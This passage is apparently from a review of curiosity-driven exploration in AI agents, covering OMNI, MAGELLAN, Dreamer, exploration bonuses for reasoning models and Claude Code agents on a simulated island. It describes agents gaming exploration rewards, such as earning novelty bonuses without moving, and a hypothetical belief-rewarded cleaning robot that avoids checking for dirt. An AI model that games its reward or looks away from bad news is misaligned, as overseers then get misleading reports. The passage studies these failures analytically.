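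Information gain, by contrast, was an average per action, which falls with repetition. On the study's logarithmic scale, the first use of an action in a situation counts for 0.69 and the tenth for 0.10, even if the player needs ten pieces of wood. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a player could also score highly by trying useless actions everywhere. Their measure counts attempts rather than how much a player's beliefs change, so its poor result is weak evidence about whether people want to understand how the game works.

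The recordings of children talking to themselves may capture something the three measures leave out. Among ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions showed no such relation. The sample is very small, and children who are doing well may simply have more goals to state.

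### When an agent also learns what counts as a situation

In *Crafter*, the researchers decided which situations counted as different. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared agents that are given such distinctions with agents that have to learn their own. Both explored a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava.

Among the agents given a list of positions, those seeking information gain discovered the most, but they often slid off the ice into the lava while learning to predict where they would slip. Agents seeking empowerment stayed where they started and never died. Adding the two rewards led to more discoveries per death.

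The other agents used a program called Dreamer, which learns from images to describe each situation in its own internal code. This caused a new problem for novelty seekers because the code kept changing slightly during training. Familiar places therefore counted as new, and the agents earned novelty rewards without going anywhere.

Dreamer agents rewarded for information gain kept watching randomly moving walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues say that in practice, contrary to what theory suggests, information gain often confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. Their formula offers a simpler explanation. It measures how much the agent's belief about the current situation changes when it sees that situation, not how much its beliefs about how the world works change. Each toss of a fair coin changes the first kind of belief from fifty-fifty to certainty, so the agent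 receives a bonus of 1 bit per toss forever. The bonus therefore behaves like surprise, and its failure is not evidence against using information gain about how the world works.

The researchers also trained Dreamer agents in safe and dangerous grids, with and without randomness, and tested them on new layouts with extrinsic reward. Agents that had sought novelty or information gain did better in predictable grids, and those that had sought empowerment did better in random ones. Agents that had sought both information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as those that had sought only one of the two.

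Mantiuk and colleagues tested no people, but how people group situations may matter in the picture maze too. Someone who treats the 50 pictures as separate will keep finding unfamiliar ones for a long time, while someone who thinks of them all as "the random part" will find them familiar after a few clicks. The novelty model counts every picture separately. Researchers could ask participants to sort the pictures into groups before the later rounds, then check whether those who group the random ones together lose interest sooner.

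## Attempts to make agents selective in the way people are

A person who treats all 50 random pictures as "the random part" has a sense of which differences matter. Exploration bonuses don't include this sense, and even a bonus for learning progress can mislead an agent. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can keep improving at collecting two, then three, and the bonus may reward each of these as much as a new skill. Since 2023, researchers have tried to supply the missing sense with language models, which are trained on huge amounts of human writing, including a great deal about what people find interesting or dull.

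### Language models that choose the tasks

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) trained agents in *Crafter* on one task at a time. Their program first estimates learning progress by keeping two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task. One average lags behind the other, so a gap between them means that the agent is improving or forgetting. The program then prompts a language model with what the agent can already do and uses it to label other tasks as interesting or boring. The program multiplies the selection weight of each task labeled boring by 0.001.

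The researchers counted 15 of the game's tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also tested the method in BabyAI, a small grid of rooms where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. The median results over ten runs were:

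| How the program chose tasks | *Crafter* tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting *Crafter* tasks learned, of 15 | BabyAI tasks learned, of 1,364 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and a language model's judgement | 82 | 14 | 8 |

Agents that concentrated on interesting tasks also learned more of the boring ones, probably because making a stone pickaxe involves collecting plenty of wood. Choosing tasks with a language model worked almost as well as using a perfect filter built for comparison. But most of the boring tasks were repeats of interesting ones with a different number, so the experiment mainly shows that a language model can recognise repetition. Tasks that some people find interesting and others find boring would be a harder test.

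*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had the language model invent the tasks as well. The model describes a task, then writes code for a simulated world and its rewards. A second check discards the task if it is not interestingly different from earlier ones. Otherwise an agent practises it, and the outcome goes into an archive that guides later proposals. In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the check discarded one.

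Without the archive or the judgements of interest, the system produced less varied tasks, although this comparison assumed that agents could learn every task. In runs with real training, the full system also scored higher on a measure of progress. That measure counts a task only if a language model rates it as interesting, so it favours a system that selects tasks in the same way. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) also uses a language model, to choose which places in an archive an agent should return to and explore from.

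Interesting tasks don't necessarily prepare an agent for anything in particular. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write practice levels for a specific game, *Craftax*, a harder relative of *Crafter*. Early levels might supply tools and workstations that later levels take away. The system prioritizes building on levels with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Atkinson's theory of motivation uses the same formula.

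After two billion steps, these agents averaged 48.55 points on *Craftax*, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, training on the game itself. They made iron armour in 47 percent of games, compared with 15 percent for the best alternative.

When the language model received a description of the game but not the agent's results, the score fell to 41.12. Its general knowledge of what makes a good challenge was therefore no help without information about what this agent could do. The system's formula, like Atkinson's, can also favour tasks that depend on luck, so Mitsides and colleagues suggest adding a measure of learning progress.

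### Whether language models share human taste

*OMNI* assumes that a language model finds roughly the same things interesting as people do. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing language models' interest ratings of 18 maths problems, mostly from or based on school competitions, with those of 63 people who had studied maths in college. The models' average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. Ratings from half the people accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models did about as well as could be expected. However, one of the problems was 28 + 13, and a few such easy judgements can make agreement look better than it is.

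The models' interest ratings may also depend on different factors than people's do. Among models trained to reason at length, difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in interest ratings, compared with an average of 47 percent for individual people. An agent that uses such a model to select tasks might simply choose hard ones.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared automated judgements of interest with mathematicians' own choices. Contributors to Mathlib, a library of computer-checked proofs, mark some theorems as main results. Given one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same subfield, a language model that saw only the statements ranked the marked one higher 76 percent of the time. A formula based on features such as the length of the statement and the proof did so 78 percent of the time, and combining the two raised this to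 81 percent. When the model could also see the proofs, it did about as well as the formula on main results and better on lists of notable theorems. Gangloff attributes the better performance to the model's knowledge of which results people teach and survey. That knowledge is less useful to an agent exploring a subject nobody has taught.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) raises the more basic objection that people and AI systems know different things and learn in different ways, so what helps a person make progress may not help an agent. The *Craftax* result without feedback is consistent with this.

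### Predicting progress on untried goals

An agent could instead predict its own progress, but this is difficult when it has many goals. People offered 64 versions of a game could barely tell where they were improving. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent 25,000 goals in a text game, ranging from picking up an object to growing a lion, which requires growing other things first. 80 percent of the goals were impossible, and only 0.1 percent, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose evenly would try each goal about 20 times in 500,000 attempts, too few to measure progress on each one separately.

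MAGELLAN trains a copy of the agent's language model to predict the chance of success from the description of a goal. The copy learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so success at growing one plant also raises its predictions for others. The program keeps earlier versions of the predictor and calculates

progress = |current prediction − earlier prediction|

If the predicted chance of growing a carrot has risen from 0.10 to 0.30, the predicted progress is 0.20, even if the agent has never tried to grow one. The agent favours goals with high predicted progress but chooses some at random, and the share chosen at random falls from 100 to 20 percent during training.

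Over eight runs, agents using MAGELLAN reached at least 90 percent success on every type of possible goal, while agents that chose goals at random or tracked each goal separately did not. Agents that used the researchers' grouping of the goals learned faster than those using MAGELLAN, partly because all the impossible goals were in one group and were easy to discard. On goals absent from training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking and 0.09 for the researchers' groups.

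The experiment directly tests a lesson from people, since Gaven and colleagues cite the human studies of learning progress as part of their motivation. They caution against generalizing from a small language model in a controlled world. The game was also deterministic, so the experiment shows that the agent can give up on impossible goals but not that it can resist the noisy-TV problem.

### Bonuses for unusual reasoning

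Researchers also use exploration bonuses to train language models themselves. In the usual training for reasoning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. This training cannot reinforce a method the model never tries, and the solutions tend to become more alike as training continues.

*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for surprising answers, meaning those whose words it had given a low probability. Nonsense is surprising too, so the bonus has a cap that depends on the ordinary reward. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a count-based bonus and ignores isolated spikes in it, to discourage aimless exploration. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives the bonus only for correct solutions and measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model, so that the standard stays fixed during training. *SuS* (2026)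 rewards surprising strategies and reports a 17.4 percent relative increase in the share of maths problems solved in one attempt, which would take a model from 40 percent to about 47.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) found that adding a random network distillation bonus to the training reward made solutions more varied, but maths scores fell slightly and the model did worse on tests of general abilities. The reward depends only on maths answers, so it does not fall when the model forgets other things.

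Their remedy is to train two copies of the model. The explorer copy receives

r = correctness + λ·novelty, with the novelty term only for correct answers

where correctness is 1 or −1. (The full formula also penalizes very long answers.) With λ = 0.5, a correct solution with a novelty of 0.6 earns 1.3, while an equally novel wrong one earns −1. The researchers keep the shortest acceptable correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in all, and train the student copy on them. The student then trains without a bonus. With 300 training steps in total, this method gave better average maths scores than ordinary training for all three small models tested, and it also beat ordinary training that ran four times as long.

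These bonuses only loosely resemble curiosity. They reward unusual features of the model's own text rather than discoveries about the world, and the answer checker mostly determines which outputs are reinforced.

The simulated robots in *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) come closer to being curious about the world. They learned commands that combined an action, a colour and a shape, and trained on 60 of the 180 combinations. Robots with a curiosity bonus carried out 85.1 percent of the other commands, compared with 41 percent for those without it. With twice as much training, the robots without the bonus reached 80.8 percent, so the bonus mainly sped up learning. It measures changes in beliefs about the current situation, as in Mantiuk and colleagues' experiments, so a source of noise might have trapped these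 robots too.

### What exploration without a score reveals

In interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Scores on this test rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that models have become better at finding the information they need. The higher scores do not show that models explore for the sake of exploring, because the reward could explain the exploration without any curiosity, as in Dubey and Griffiths' paid quiz. Better memory, planning or general knowledge of games could also raise the scores.

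To test for an intrinsic motive, researchers would have to offer the model information that cannot improve its score, and preferably require it to give up something small in return, as they have done with people and monkeys. Even then, a model that made that trade might be imitating the curious people in its training data.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether. They put 13 agents, each built from the coding assistant Claude Code, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. Given no task, the agents climbed hills, stacked blocks, invented sports and ran experiments on the island's physics.

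A file in the agents' workspace described them as curious and easily bored, so they may just have been following that description. The researchers also ran five agents without the file, but those agents had still learned from human writing about play and exploration. The exploring proved useful later, when the researchers asked agents to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point. Experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects in an hour, and new agents averaged 3.5.

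### Weighting information by its usefulness

Dubey and Griffiths' model implies that people should be most curious about things they expect to need. The equivalent for an agent would be

bonus = chance of needing the knowledge × information gain

If a robot has an 80 percent chance of working in the kitchen and a 10 percent chance of working in the attic, multiplying information by those chances makes 1 bit about the kitchen worth 0.8 and 3 bits about the attic worth 0.3. This formula is an analogy, since none of the systems above uses it. The *Craftax* experiment comes closest because its levels prepare the agent for a known game, but the researchers did not vary how much usefulness counted.

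The lesson transfers only if the agent can predict what it will need. This is realistic for a robot with a fixed job, but harder in an unfamiliar world. On the island, six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the designers had not known was possible. Using this technique, one of them later took 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. After the researchers erased the technique from its notes, it took 19 minutes. An agent that explored only what seemed useful might never have tried throwing in mid-jump.

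Gangloff's results also suggest that interest and usefulness differ. How much later proofs used a theorem only weakly predicted which theorems mathematicians singled out (58 to 63 percent of pairs ranked correctly), and adding this measure to the other features did not improve the predictions. Usefulness in proofs is only one kind of usefulness, but a designer who wants an agent to share mathematicians' interests should not rely on it alone.

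### Costs for danger and rewards for beliefs

Fear of heights would be a better model than information avoidance for penalizing dangerous exploration by agents, because a patient who leaves an envelope sealed is avoiding bad news, not an injury. Losing reward for breaking a pipe gives a robot a reason to be careful. If it instead lost reward for every leak it found, it would have a reason not to inspect the pipes.

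A penalty for danger works only if the agent can predict harm, which Mantiuk and colleagues' agents could not do while they were still learning about the ice. Adding empowerment helped in that experiment, which is some evidence that a second motive can make exploration safer. Punjwani and Goldblum instead confine the damage to an explorer that nobody will use. This works for software because a damaged copy can be thrown away. Cloos and colleagues recommend that agents play in simulated worlds, because improvising with a car on a real road is dangerous.

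Designers who reward an agent for what it believes also risk making it avoid information, as people can. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point an hour whenever it believes the floor is more likely clean than dirty. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the floor is clean, it earns the full point without looking. Looking would carry a 30 percent chance of finding dirt and earning nothing until it has cleaned up, so it does better not to look. If it thinks the chance that the floor is clean is only 30 percent, it earns nothing unless it looks, so it looks.

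This is the reverse of how investors check their accounts, and closer to the theories in which people avoid feedback to protect a good opinion of themselves. The robot's incentive not to look also depends on the exact reward. If it earned points equal to its estimated probability that there is no dirt, looking would give 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 points on average, the same as not looking. The chance to clean up any dirt would then make looking worthwhile.

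The warning applies only if the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the agent controls what it observes, and nothing else can correct those beliefs. The argument is sound under those conditions, but there seems to be no experiment on whether trained agents learn to look away from bad news. A bonus for information gain avoids the problem because it does not depend on whether the news is good. The island agents also had no reward for their beliefs, and one of them audited its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the catches were not genuine, and cancelled the record.

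### Specialists and closed doors

A lasting interest lets a person build on what they already know, and agents might benefit from specializing too. The 13 island agents started out identical but developed different habits. One drew figures on the ground with blocks in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its notes each time to find a shape it had not yet made. This shows that specialization can arise without a reward for it, but not that it helps. A group of specialists would learn more than the same number of generalists only if they discovered different things and shared them. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share what they find, but in this experiment each agent was alone.

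If every agent used the same language model to judge what is interesting, they might all specialize in the same thing. Mishra and colleagues found that most single models failed to reproduce the range of people's ratings. On a measure where lower is better, the best single model scored 12.4, while two halves of the human group scored 9.5 against each other. Pools of several models scored about 9.1, so using more than one model as a judge may help.

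However, specialists may not need very different tastes. Gangloff found that individual mathematicians have stable preferences, but these are small compared with the preferences they share, and subfields do not differ measurably in what they value. People may specialize more because of what they know than because of what they find interesting.

Rewarding agents for diverse behavior does not guarantee that they explore everything either. The method *Diversity Is All You Need* gives an agent a randomly chosen skill label in each run and rewards it for reaching situations that reveal the label. Viteri and colleagues built a small environment in which any agent that maximizes this reward takes the one informative action in at most half of all runs.

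An agent's notes can also keep it from some activities. Unlike all the others, the agent that drew figures never stood on a raised platform, because it had not recorded the combination of moves needed to climb one. Another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent built significantly taller towers.

A false note can have the same effect as the sentence about girls' interests in the folder experiments, because it discourages the attempts that would prove it wrong. The comparison with identity ends there, because nothing suggests that the agent thought towers were for other agents or expected to feel out of place. A false note may also be easier to overcome. One agent had recorded that the island's rock could not be placed, but it tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the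 highest point.

A filter for interest can exclude a task before the agent has tried it. If the language model in *OMNI* wrongly labels a task boring, the agent practices it about a thousandth as much as it otherwise would. *OMNI-EPIC* discards such tasks without any training. MAGELLAN still makes a fifth of its choices at random at the end of training, but with 25,000 goals, those random choices lead to a carnivore goal only about once in 5,000 attempts.
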